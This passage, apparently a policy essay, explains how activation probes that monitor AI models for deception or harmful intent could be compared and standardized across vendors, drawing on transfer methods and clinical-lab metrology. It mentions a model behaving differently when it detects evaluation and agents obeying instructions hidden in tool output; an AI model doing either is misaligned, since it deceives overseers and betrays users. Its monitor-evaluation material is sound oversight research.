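# Standardizing third-party activation monitors across AI vendors

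## Activation monitors and the vocabulary of measurement

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a running AI model and outputs a score for some property, such as deception or harmful intent. If two AI vendors each report to a regulator that a deception monitor fired on 0.1% of conversations last month, the regulator can't assume that the two figures mean the same thing. A doctor can usually assume this about cholesterol results from two hospitals because of long work on standards for the blood test, but activation monitors have no such history. As of December 2026, no regulator appears to run a scheme that compares monitors across vendors, and the idea remains a proposal.

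Whether standardizing third-party activation monitors across AI vendors could work depends partly on how people build the monitors and partly on what makes any two readings comparable.

### Building a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is called the activation, and its length is the model's width. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, because the model learns how to compute them during training. Anyone building a monitor therefore has to use examples to find out how the numbers vary with the property of interest.

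The simplest activation monitor is a probe, usually one weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the recipe as Google DeepMind follows it, for probes that now run in public versions of its Gemini model. In outline it goes like this:

1. Collect texts and label each one, say 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest.
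2. Run every text through the model and record the activations at one layer, typically near the middle of the stack.
3. Fit a direction w, which is a list of weights with one weight for each number in the activation, and an offset b, which is a single number.
4. Score a new text by multiplying each number in its activation h by the matching weight, adding up the products, and adding b. In symbols, the score is w·h + b.
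5. Choose a threshold. A score above it raises an alarm.

Scoring costs very little, since the model computes its activations anyway.

The recipe leaves much open, including how to turn the activations from a text's many tokens into one score. Kramár and colleagues' baseline probe averages over all tokens. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI used either the last token alone or the largest value that each number in the activations reached across the text. An average over rescaled activations did substantially worse in their tests than the last token. The deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) read layer 20 and average over every token of the response except the final five. These are all reasonable choices, and two vendors could make different ones while both correctly saying that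 they run a probe.

They could also fit the direction differently. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of the deceptive texts, averages those of the honest texts, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the deceptive average and μ⁻ the honest one. Logistic regression instead turns each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast, the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression uses every training example and can separate groups that their centres separate badly.

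A toy model with activations of two numbers shows the difference. Three honest texts have activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three deceptive ones have (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4). The honest average is (2, 2) and the deceptive average is (4, 2), so the difference of means gives w = (2, 0). *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) sets the offset with a simple rule that puts the alarm threshold midway between the two groups' average scores. Those averages are 4 and 8 here, so b = −6 places the threshold at zero. Logistic regression on the same six points, with only a light penalty on large weights, approaches the direction (1, −1), for which b = −1 centres the threshold between the groups.

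| Text | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic-regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (0, 0) | −6 | −1 |
| Honest 2 | (2, 2) | −2 | −1 |
| Honest 3 | (4, 4) | 2 | −1 |
| Deceptive 1 | (2, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| Deceptive 2 | (4, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Deceptive 3 | (6, 4) | 6 | 1 |

Logistic regression separates the groups perfectly, but the difference of means does not. In both groups, the two numbers rise and fall together for some reason unrelated to deception, perhaps the length of the text. The direction that logistic regression finds cancels this shared variation by subtracting the second number. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls such a direction a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. The difference of means gives a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In the toy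 model, this is w = (2, 0), because deception changes the first number but not the second.

The filter's advantage lasts only while the nuisance behaves as it did in training. If an honest text has the activation (2, −1), logistic regression scores it at 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and raises a false alarm, while the difference of means scores it at −2 and raises none. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which proposed difference-of-means probes for this reason among others, found that they were about as accurate as logistic regression on real models and that their directions had more causal influence on the models' outputs.

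The method used to fit a probe also matters for standardization. The difference of means is a closed formula, so two laboratories with the same activations and labels get the same direction. With logistic regression, the direction also depends on a setting that controls the penalty on large weights. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* sets it to 1, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sets it to 10.

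### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Recall is the share of true cases that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For the same probe, both rates depend on the threshold. With the threshold at zero, the difference-of-means probe in the table flags two of the three deceptive texts and one of the three honest ones, for a recall of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 4 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 33%. Lowering it to −4 flags all three deceptive texts and two of the honest ones.

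Researchers therefore like to report a figure that does not depend on the threshold. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

so that a tie counts half. The table holds nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest text. Under the difference of means, the deceptive text scores higher in six pairs and ties in two, which gives 7/9, or 0.78. Logistic regression reaches 1.0, the maximum. Guessing gives 0.5.

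AUROC suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model's activations contain some information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it for that purpose and leaves strict limits on false alarms to future work. A vendor with millions of users needs those limits, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases under them. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the positive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Gao, at Alibaba Cloud, reports a more extreme case, in which a probe was meant to predict when an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold that Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which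 the agent obeyed.

A regulator can see the same alarm rate from two vendors even when one vendor's model deceives people five times as often as the other's. Suppose each vendor handled a million conversations and had about 1,000 alarms, so both report a rate of 0.1%. At the first vendor, 1,000 conversations were deceptive. The monitor had a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, so it raised 900 true alarms and about 100 false ones. At the second, 5,000 conversations were deceptive. The monitor had a recall of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, so it raised 500 true alarms and about 500 false ones.

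The unit of counting can distort comparisons just as much. A monitor that scores every message has many chances to fire in one conversation. Gao calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per chance becomes 40.1% over ten independent chances (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At 0.1% per message, a harmless conversation of ten messages would set off an alarm about 1% of the time. Two vendors with identical monitors and traffic can therefore report rates that differ tenfold if one reports the share of messages flagged and the other the share of conversations. Messages in the same conversation are not independent, so the true gap would usually be smaller, and readers cannot compute it from the headline figure.

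### The same weights in another model

Giving both vendors literally the same probe would not work because models differ in width and depth, as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) explains. Among the models tested, activations ranged from 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and a probe with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to an activation of 2,048 numbers. Layer numbers don't match either, since layer 20 can be near the end of one model and in the middle of another.

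Equal widths do not ensure that a monitor trained on one model will work on another. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 4,096 numbers per activation, so a monitor trained on one will run on the other and return a score. But training does not tie the first number in one model to the first number in the other, and the two models may use different coordinate axes.

The toy model's probes fail on a second model that holds the same information with its two numbers in the opposite order. The honest texts stay at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), but the deceptive ones move to (0, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 6). The difference-of-means probe from the first model now gives both sets of texts the same scores, −6, −2 and 2, so its AUROC is 0.5. The logistic-regression probe gives every honest text −1 and every deceptive text −3, so it ranks every deceptive text below every honest one. The second model's deception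 is no harder to detect, since a probe fitted to it afresh would do as well as the original did on the first model. Using a probe on another model without retraining, which researchers call transfer, first requires a way to map one model's coordinates onto the other's.

### Terms from metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with instruments that give different readings of the same quantity. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) gives the field's standard definitions. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body, publishes it on behalf of a joint committee of eight organizations. A kitchen scale can illustrate the definitions that matter here.

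The measurand is the "quantity intended to be measured". A cook who wants the mass of the flour but reads off the combined mass of flour and bowl has measured the wrong quantity, even though the scale works. "Deception" is a loose specification of a measurand. *AgentDecept* divides it into falsification, concealment and equivocation, and one vendor's monitor might cover all three while another's covers only falsification.

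Calibration has two steps. A cook calibrating a scale first places a 500 g weight on it and sees a reading of 510 g. The cook then uses the relation between the two values to correct later readings, and states how uncertain the correction is. Machine-learning papers often call a threshold "calibrated" when someone has set it to meet a false-alarm target. That is closer to turning the scale's dial until it reads zero, which OIML calls adjustment and warns against confusing with calibration.

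A reference material is a substance that is uniform and stable enough to check instruments against. A sealed bag of sugar of known mass could check a kitchen scale, and OIML's examples include fish tissue with a stated dioxin content. A reference material can be used to calibrate an instrument only if it has an assigned value. Ideally it is also commutable, meaning that it behaves in the instrument as real samples do. For activation monitors, the candidates are labelled transcript sets and models with known behaviour.

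Traceability is an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations that links a reading to an agreed reference. The cook checks the scale against a shop-bought weight, whose maker checked it against a laboratory's weight, which the laboratory had checked against the national standard. Every link adds some uncertainty. OIML defines two results as comparable if both trace back to the same reference. The distance from Paris to London and the distance from the Earth to the Moon are comparable, despite their very different sizes, because both trace to the metre. The two vendors' figures of 0.1% are identical but not yet comparable, because they don't trace to a common reference.

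Repeatability is agreement between measurements made under the same conditions, as when a cook weighs an egg five times on the same scale within a few minutes. Reproducibility is agreement when the place, people and equipment change, as when a neighbour weighs the egg on another scale. A monitor can be repeatable without being reproducible. A trained probe always gives the same score for the same stored activations, but Kramár and colleagues found that retraining a probe from a different random starting point could change its performance considerably, especially for probes more complex than a weighted sum. A second laboratory that follows the same training procedure may therefore produce a probe that performs differently.

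OIML states that measurement does not apply to nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. The labels "deceptive" and "not deceptive" are also nominal. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025), by Bilson, Cox and colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, points out that most machine-learning classifiers produce nominal outputs. It adds that neither the vocabulary of measurement nor its companion guide on uncertainty explains how to state the uncertainty of such an output. The paper proposes that a classifier report a probability for every possible class, and that laboratories derive the uncertainty from those probabilities. It also lists sources of uncertainty that do not arise when weighing an object, including errors in the training labels and inputs that could have come from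 either class.

This is less of a problem for the regulator's project than it sounds, because OIML accepts counting as measurement. A monitor's verdict on one conversation is a label, but the share of conversations it flags comes from counting. The official vocabulary is also being revised. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee decided in January 2026 to send the final draft of a new edition, which expands the treatment of nominal properties, to its member organizations for a six-month vote.

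### Audit tests and live monitors

A regulator could use a monitor in an audit test or on live traffic. In an audit test, an auditor runs a fixed set of conversations through a model once, perhaps before release, and reads the monitor's scores. The auditor knows which conversations are deceptive and can therefore compute recall and the false-alarm rate. A live monitor runs continuously on real traffic. Nobody has labelled that traffic, so the vendor can directly observe only how often the monitor fires. An alarm from a live monitor may also block a reply, stop an agent or call in a human reviewer.

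The 0.1% figure comes from a live monitor, and interpreting it requires the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, which can only be measured on labelled conversations. Using rates from an audit test assumes that real traffic resembles the test, which is often untrue. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, a shift that will occur in any popular product. In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

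Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, warns that a model that is capable of deception and can detect when it is being evaluated might appear harmless in tests but act differently once deployed. A live monitor measures the model during actual use, but it runs on the vendor's computers, so outsiders see only what the vendor shares.

### Four views

Proposals for making such readings comparable differ mainly in what they would standardize. Under one, a regulator could run a single monitor on every vendor's model, after using a shared set of texts to give the models' activations common coordinates, as Bakker and Louizos do. Another would let vendors build their own monitors but require each monitor to pass a common test. A third, the closest to Apollo Research's call for deeper access, would let outside auditors see each model's internals and build a separate monitor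 for it. A fourth would judge models by their outputs rather than their activations. Its supporters can cite *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), which compared monitors of harmful requests with the models' own refusals at equal false-alarm rates.

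## The case for one monitor run on every vendor's model

The most direct way to make two vendors' readings comparable is to use the same monitor for both. A regulator would develop the monitor using models it can study freely, then apply it with the same weights and offset to every vendor's model.

A shared monitor uses one set of design choices, many of which could differ if vendors built their own probes. If it fires five times as often on one vendor's model as on another's, the regulator has fewer innocent explanations to rule out.

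Bakker and Louizos, who work at Qualcomm AI Research, argue that a monitor that needs no labels from a new model would save developers work. Developers normally have to collect labelled activations, choose a layer, and fit and validate another probe for each new model, and an update to the model can degrade a probe that used to work. The two researchers also argue that developers could build the monitor on open models and give it to a company that shares neither its model nor its data. Regulators would also benefit, because vendors that supply no labelled examples can't pick ones that make their models look good.

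Running one monitor on every model is difficult because each model has its own coordinates, as in the toy model with swapped numbers. The methods below get around this by running the same texts through every model and using them as reference points.

### Angles to shared anchor texts

Two models with unrelated coordinates may still represent the same pairs of texts as similar. Bakker and Louizos build on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models converge on a common pattern of similarities as they become more capable. If that is right, a text's similarity to a fixed set of other texts should be roughly the same in every capable model. The fixed texts are called anchors, and the method works like this:

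1. Pick the anchors, which need no labels. Bakker and Louizos drew them at random from each task's own training data, 300 for questions of fact and for mathematics and 600 for safety.
2. Run every anchor through the model, record the activation at every layer, and join the layers end to end into one long list. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, so its list has 131,072 numbers.
3. Do the same with a new text, and compute the angle between its list and each anchor's list.
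4. Train an ordinary probe on these angles, using labelled texts from one model.
5. Freeze the probe and apply it to the angles from another model.

The angle between two lists u and v is

θ(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

where u·v is a sum of products, as in a probe's score, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles whatever the model's width and depth, and the seventeenth angle always refers to the seventeenth anchor. Joining the layers also means that nobody has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

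Suppose that model A has activations of two numbers and model B has activations of three, with a single layer each. Two anchors and two new texts have these activations:

| Text | Model A | Model B | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) | 0° | 90° |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 1, −2) | 90° | 0° |
| Honest | (4, 3) | (10, 11, 2) | 36.9° | 53.1° |
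| Deceptive | (3, 4) | (11, 10, −2) | 53.1° | 36.9° |

For the honest text and anchor 1, model A gives 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.8 and model B gives (10 + 22 + 4) / (15 × 3) = 36/45 = 0.8, so the angle is 36.9° in both. The activations look nothing alike, but every angle is the same in both models. A probe trained on model A might subtract the angle to anchor 2 from the angle to anchor 1. It scores the honest text at about −16 and the deceptive one at about 16, and the unchanged probe gives the same scores on model B. Angles in real models match only approximately, so the method's value depends on how closely they agree.

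### Results for anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos tested this on six open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models from Meta, one Mistral model and three Qwen models from Alibaba. They used each model in turn as the target and took probes from the other five. Several models solved too few mathematics problems to train a probe on, so they used a separate pool of four for the mathematics test: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

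The tasks differ in what the probe predicts. On MMLU and SciQ, two sets of multiple-choice questions, the probe uses the model's activations just before the answer to predict which option is correct. BeaverTails and Toxic-chat are collections of user prompts, many of them harmful. Each model replied to 1,000 prompts from each collection, a separate safety classifier labelled the replies safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts those labels from the activations. On MATH-500, the probe uses activations from the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be right.

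The table gives AUROC. "Average transfer" is the mean over all source models. "Selected source" uses the probe that did best on the other source models, so choosing it requires no labels from the target.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Average transfer | Selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
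| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Within one model, a probe that uses angles instead of activations performs only slightly worse, and it performs better in mathematics. On MMLU and SciQ, moving the probe to another model barely reduces its performance. On MATH-500, a probe trained without any labels from the target model did as well as an ordinary probe trained on that model.

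The paper's main result is that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the same-model AUROC above chance. Since guessing gives 0.5, the figure for Toxic-chat is (0.836 − 0.5) / (0.875 − 0.5), or about 90%. By type of task, the probes kept 99.1% for predicting which option a model will choose, 90.7% for predicting which option is correct, 88.1% for mathematics and 85.0% for safety. Safety, the property a safety regulator cares about most, therefore transferred worst, and the figure for BeaverTails alone is 81%.

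Recall fell further than AUROC. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an anchored probe trained on the target caught 82.0% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails, and a transferred one caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat the figures were 65.9% and 53.0%. The BeaverTails numbers are imprecise because only 2% to 12% of the models' replies were unsafe, which left 4 to 24 unsafe cases in a test set of 200 prompts.

Transfer seems to depend on anchoring. On the trivia tasks, ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the pair of equal width, averaged an AUROC of 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, while anchored probes averaged 0.940.

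Several other results matter for a regulator that wants to build its monitor on cheap, open models. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. On the correct-answer task, probes from the six-model pool scored between 0.902 and 0.944 on three models from outside it, made by the Allen Institute for AI, Google and OpenAI, although safety and mathematics probes did much worse on some of these. A terser prompt lowered AUROC by 0.11 for ordinary probes and by about 0.01 for transferred ones. Varying the number of anchors between 100 and 400 made little difference.

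A separate study, *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026), supports shared coordinates using anchors unrelated to the monitored property. Kim and Han took 300 prompts from general benchmarks as anchors, read one layer per model, and used the cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself. They held out one of five model families at a time. For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, probes trained on the other families averaged 0.95 over ten properties, but Google's Gemma fitted the pattern much less well.

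Some of those ten tests were easy. The toxicity test, for example, compared toxic online comments with news articles, which a probe could tell apart by style. The average was also 0.95 on the harmful-request test, which is more informative because both kinds of prompt came from the same dataset. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer by how well the families' directions aligned, which seems to require labelled prompts on every model, including the one held out.

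### Rotating a probe into another model

The anchored method must compare every new text with every anchor. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) use the anchors only once, to find a rotation that maps one model's coordinates onto another's. They then apply that rotation to the probe.

Let A and B hold the anchors' activations in the two models, one row per anchor, after subtracting each model's average. The best rotation, in the sense that it brings the rows of A as close as possible to the rows of B, has a known formula called the orthogonal Procrustes solution:

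BᵀA = UΣVᵀ, and R = UVᵀ

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation (Vᵀ), a stretch along separate axes (Σ) and another rotation (U). Leaving out the stretch gives R, which rotates activations without changing their lengths or the angles between them. A probe with weights w in model A becomes a probe with weights Rw in model B. If the models differ in width, R still preserves lengths and angles, but only within the directions the anchors cover. 600 anchors cover at most 599 directions, and any part of the probe outside them is lost.

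In the toy example, the difference of means in model A is w = (3, 4) − (4, 3) = (−1, 1). The rotation fitted to the two anchors maps w to (1/3, −1/3, −4/3) in model B. The honest text scores −1 in model A and −3 in model B, while the deceptive text scores 1 and 3. The deceptive text ranks higher in both models, but model B's scores are three times as large because its activations for these texts are three times as long. With an alarm threshold of 2, the monitor would miss the deceptive text in model A and catch it in model B, so vendors that share a probe's weights may still need different thresholds.

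Alpman and Altun fitted their rotations on 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and read one layer 60% of the way through each model. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gives 30 ordered pairs of source and target. Difference-of-means probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on two tasks that separate harmful requests from harmless ones and one that separates hard mathematics problems from easy ones. They kept 86% on TruthfulQA, where the probe separates true statements from false ones. The labels for the first three tasks depend only on the input text. Retention was lower for sycophancy, where the label depends on whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

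On XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts mixed with safe ones that resemble them, transferred probes caught 81.1% of the unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 86.0% for probes trained on the target model. The loss is small given that the transferred probes were trained without labelled examples from the target, although setting the 5% threshold did require prompts known to be safe.

However, transfer also saves few labels. Alpman and Altun calculate that a transferred probe was worth at most 4 labelled examples from the target on XSTest, 19 on the other harmful-request task, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on mathematics. They advise developers who still have the original labelled texts to train a new probe on the target instead. A regulator that wrote its own test texts would always have them, so it would prefer transfer only if it wanted one rule for all vendors or wanted to keep the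 labelled texts secret. A rotation keeps them secret because the vendor sees only ordinary sentences and the finished weights.

### Why maps with a better fit transferred worse

A rotation is a rigid way of matching two models, and more flexible maps can match the anchors better. Alpman and Altun tried five, including small neural networks and ridge regression, which predicts each number in one model's activation as a weighted sum of the numbers in the other's. With 600 anchors, all five predicted held-out anchor activations more accurately than the rotation, with an average cosine between prediction and truth of 0.66 to 0.71, against 0.60 for the rotation. But all five transferred probes less well, with a median AUROC over four tasks of 0.81 to 0.85, against 0.88 for the rotation. With 20,000 anchors, ridge regression's cosine rose to 0.80 and the rotation's to 0.65, but the rotation still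 had the higher AUROC, at 0.891 against 0.870.

This happens because the flexible maps minimize average error. Activations on neutral text vary much more along some directions than others, and in these models a quarter of the directions held 97.3% of the variation. A map can reduce its average error by fitting those directions well and giving less weight to the rest. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variation about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. But a probe can need information from the neglected directions. The TruthfulQA probe had 19.6% of its squared weight outside the top quarter, and the mathematics probe had 39.6%.

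Suppose a probe has weights (1, 1) and activations on neutral text vary little along the second direction. A map that shrinks this direction sevenfold turns the probe into roughly (1, 0.14), which gives the second number little weight. If deceptive and honest texts differ mainly in that number, the monitor fails even though the map reproduces activations on neutral text very well. A rotation avoids this problem because it cannot shrink one direction relative to another.

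The choice between the difference of means and logistic regression also affects how well a probe transfers between models. Logistic regression often uses directions with little variation to cancel nuisance variation. Alpman and Altun found that these directions correspond poorly between models, while directions with more variation correspond far better. Transferred difference-of-means probes beat logistic ones by 0.97 to 0.91 on XSTest and by 0.78 to 0.70 on mathematics. On TruthfulQA, with a related type of probe that also cancels nuisance variation, more training data raised AUROC on the source model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on the target from 0.72 to 0.62. A developer who tunes a shared monitor for accuracy on the source model may therefore make it less accurate on other models.

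Combining probes from several source models improves transfer. Alpman and Altun rotated probes from all the other model families into a target model and averaged them, which closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap to a probe trained on the target, excluding one task already near its ceiling. A regulator could do the same with a panel of open models, so that no single company's model would define the monitor.

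### Choosing between angles and rotations

Alpman and Altun also compared their rotation with the anchored method on all 30 pairs, using the same 600 sentences for both.

| | Rotation | Anchored angles |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC over four tasks, difference of means | 0.878 | 0.706 |
| Median AUROC over four tasks, logistic regression | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| Recall on XSTest at about 5% false alarms, difference of means | 81.1% | 40.6% |
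| Recall on XSTest at about 5% false alarms, logistic regression | 50.7% | 6.2% |
| Layers read | 1 | 32 to 48 |
| Storage | 7 KB | 148 MB |

The anchored probes scored between 0.75 and 0.98 when Alpman and Altun trained and tested them on the same model, so a faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation. Part of the problem seems to be that the layers were joined without rescaling, which lets layers with large values dominate the angles. Rescaling each layer first raised the anchored method's median from 0.712 to 0.735.

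The test may still have been unfavourable to anchored angles. Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the same data as the task, while this comparison used sentences unrelated to harmful requests or mathematics. The choice of anchors also affected the rotation. Its median rose from 0.878 to 0.902 with unlabelled texts from each task's own domain. With a mixture of prose, computer code, dialogue and ten other languages as anchors, a probe for malicious instructions hidden in prompts improved from 0.781 to 0.887 on an unfamiliar dataset. Anchored angles might gain more from a change of anchors, since they describe every new text entirely by its relation to them. A comparison with task-specific anchors could test this, preferably run by a group with no stake in either method.

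On present evidence the rotation is the better default, because it is more accurate in the only direct comparison here and needs far less computation. But it is too early to write either method into a standard. Bakker and Louizos published in October 2026, and the rival method outperformed theirs in November. On the same prompts, with roughly the same false-alarm rate, recall ranged from 6% to 81% depending on the mapping and how it was fitted. Differences between vendors could easily be smaller than that. A regulator could fix the anchor texts and the labelled validation texts now, leave the mapping open to replacement, and require every reading to be labelled with the mapping and probe version that produced it. It should judge new mappings by how well probes transfer, because choosing by fit to the anchors would have picked the wrong one.

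### A learned adapter for each model

A third approach trains one large shared monitor, plus a small adapter for each model. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025) presents ACT-ViT, which reads the activations at every layer and token of a reply and treats them like an image, with layers and tokens as its two dimensions. It first shrinks this grid to a standard size, typically 8 layers by 100 tokens. The adapter, a single matrix fitted for each model, then converts that model's activations to a common width. Finally, a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images, predicts whether the reply is correct.

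Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the shared part on two of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, froze it, and trained only an adapter for the third. They repeated this with each model as the third, on five datasets, and beat the best earlier method in 13 of 15 cases. For instance, on TriviaQA questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, their method had an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.871 for an ordinary probe.

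ACT-ViT can find signals that move between layers and tokens, which a probe at a fixed position misses, but it needs a lot of storage. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (October 2026), which used ACT-ViT as a baseline, reports storing 106 to 122 GB of activations for each model's 99,600 TriviaQA replies.

For a regulator, the greater difficulty is that training the adapter requires labelled replies from each vendor's model, which removes the main attraction of a shared monitor. Part of the decision rule also differs between vendors, and an adapter trained on poor labels could hide a real difference between two models.

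### What a vendor would have to supply

All three methods need activations, which ordinary customers of a commercial model don't receive. Access to a model's internals is called white-box access. None of these monitors needs the model's weights or gradients, so a vendor could run the model on the texts using its own computers and pass on only the activations, or even only the scores.

The rotation requires the least from the vendor, which provides one layer's activations on 600 sentences and then a single weighted sum for each text the regulator wants to monitor. Anchored angles require activations from every layer, for both the anchors and each new text. ACT-ViT requires activations from every layer and token, along with the labelled replies. After a substantial model update, a cautious regulator would want the vendor to run the anchors again, which takes little compute with a few hundred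 short texts.

No one knows whether commercial models would give similar results. Almost all the evidence comes from open models with between 3 and 20 billion parameters, and the one test at 70 billion was limited to Llama models and used multiple-choice questions. None of these studies included a closed model from a leading laboratory, and none transferred a monitor for deliberate deception, the property covered by the regulator's two reports of 0.1%.

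## The case for a common test that each vendor's own monitor must pass

A regulator could instead standardize the test and leave the monitor to the vendor. Clinical chemistry works this way. Laboratories can choose among more than 100 commercial methods, based on several chemical principles, for measuring HbA1c, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose and manage diabetes. Doctors can still compare most results because the major manufacturers align their instruments with values that a network of reference laboratories has established.

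For activation monitors, the regulator would define the property to be detected, maintain a set of labelled cases and decide how well a monitor must perform on them. Each vendor would build whatever monitor it liked. Nobody would have to map one model's coordinates onto another's, and a vendor that already runs a well-tuned monitor, as Google DeepMind does on Gemini, could keep it. These monitors should also be a little more accurate than transferred ones, since transfer reduced recall somewhat in Alpman and Altun's tests.

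In exchange, the regulator gives up control over the layer, the training texts, the threshold and every other choice that can make two readings differ, and the test has to make up for that. The history of HbA1c suggests how much work this takes, even for a quantity that chemists can define exactly.

### How laboratories came to agree on HbA1c

Glucose in the blood gradually attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. These cells circulate for about 106 days, so the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached reflects a patient's average glucose level over the preceding weeks. HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached at one particular spot.

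English and Lenters-Westra, in *HbA1c method performance*, report that the coefficient of variation between laboratories (the standard deviation of their results divided by the average) was above 20% before 1993. For a patient with a true value of 7%, this means a standard deviation of at least 1.4 percentage points, so roughly a third of laboratories would have reported less than 5.6% or more than 8.4%. Weykamp, in *HbA1c*, gives 7% as the general treatment target and 8% as the level above which doctors should strengthen therapy, so the choice of laboratory could change the treatment. Some laboratories also measured a different quantity, since they reported all haemoglobin with glucose attached, wherever on the molecule the glucose was.

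The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a nine-year study that ended in 1993, created the pressure to fix this. It showed that patients' risk of complications closely tracked their HbA1c. Doctors could apply the finding only if a result of 7% from their local laboratory meant the same as 7% in the trial. The American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a subcommittee in April 1993, and the programme that grew out of it, now called NGSP, began in 1996.

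According to NGSP's *Background*, researchers had already prepared a "universal calibrator", a sample of known value that every laboratory would use to correct its own instrument. It worked for some methods but not others, because processing the blood into a calibrator changed how some instruments responded to it. Metrologists call such a sample non-commutable. The subcommittee therefore moved the task of calibration from laboratories to manufacturers, who could find suitable material for their own methods, and proposed checking the results with fresh blood.

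NGSP had no true reference method at first, so it adopted the method used in the trial. A central laboratory still runs that method, and secondary laboratories compare their results with the central laboratory's and work with manufacturers. Chemists call this harmonization. It makes methods agree with one another, whether or not their results are correct. Japan and Sweden each harmonized on its own method, and the three national systems gave different numbers for the same blood.

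Standardization ties results to an independently defined quantity. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) formed a working group to standardize HbA1c measurement in 1994 and published its reference method in 2002. A reference laboratory first calibrates its equipment with mixtures of pure HbA1c and pure haemoglobin without glucose. For each blood sample, it then uses an enzyme to cut a short fragment off the haemoglobin chains and measures how many of the fragments carry glucose. There were 15 approved IFCC reference laboratories in July 2025, according to minutes from NGSP (2025).

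The new method revealed that the trial's method had been reading about 2 percentage points too high, because it counted other substances as HbA1c. Correcting the scale would have turned a patient's 6% into roughly 4% overnight. The IFCC avoided the confusion by switching to a different unit, millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin, and the two networks worked out an equation that links the systems:

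NGSP (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.15

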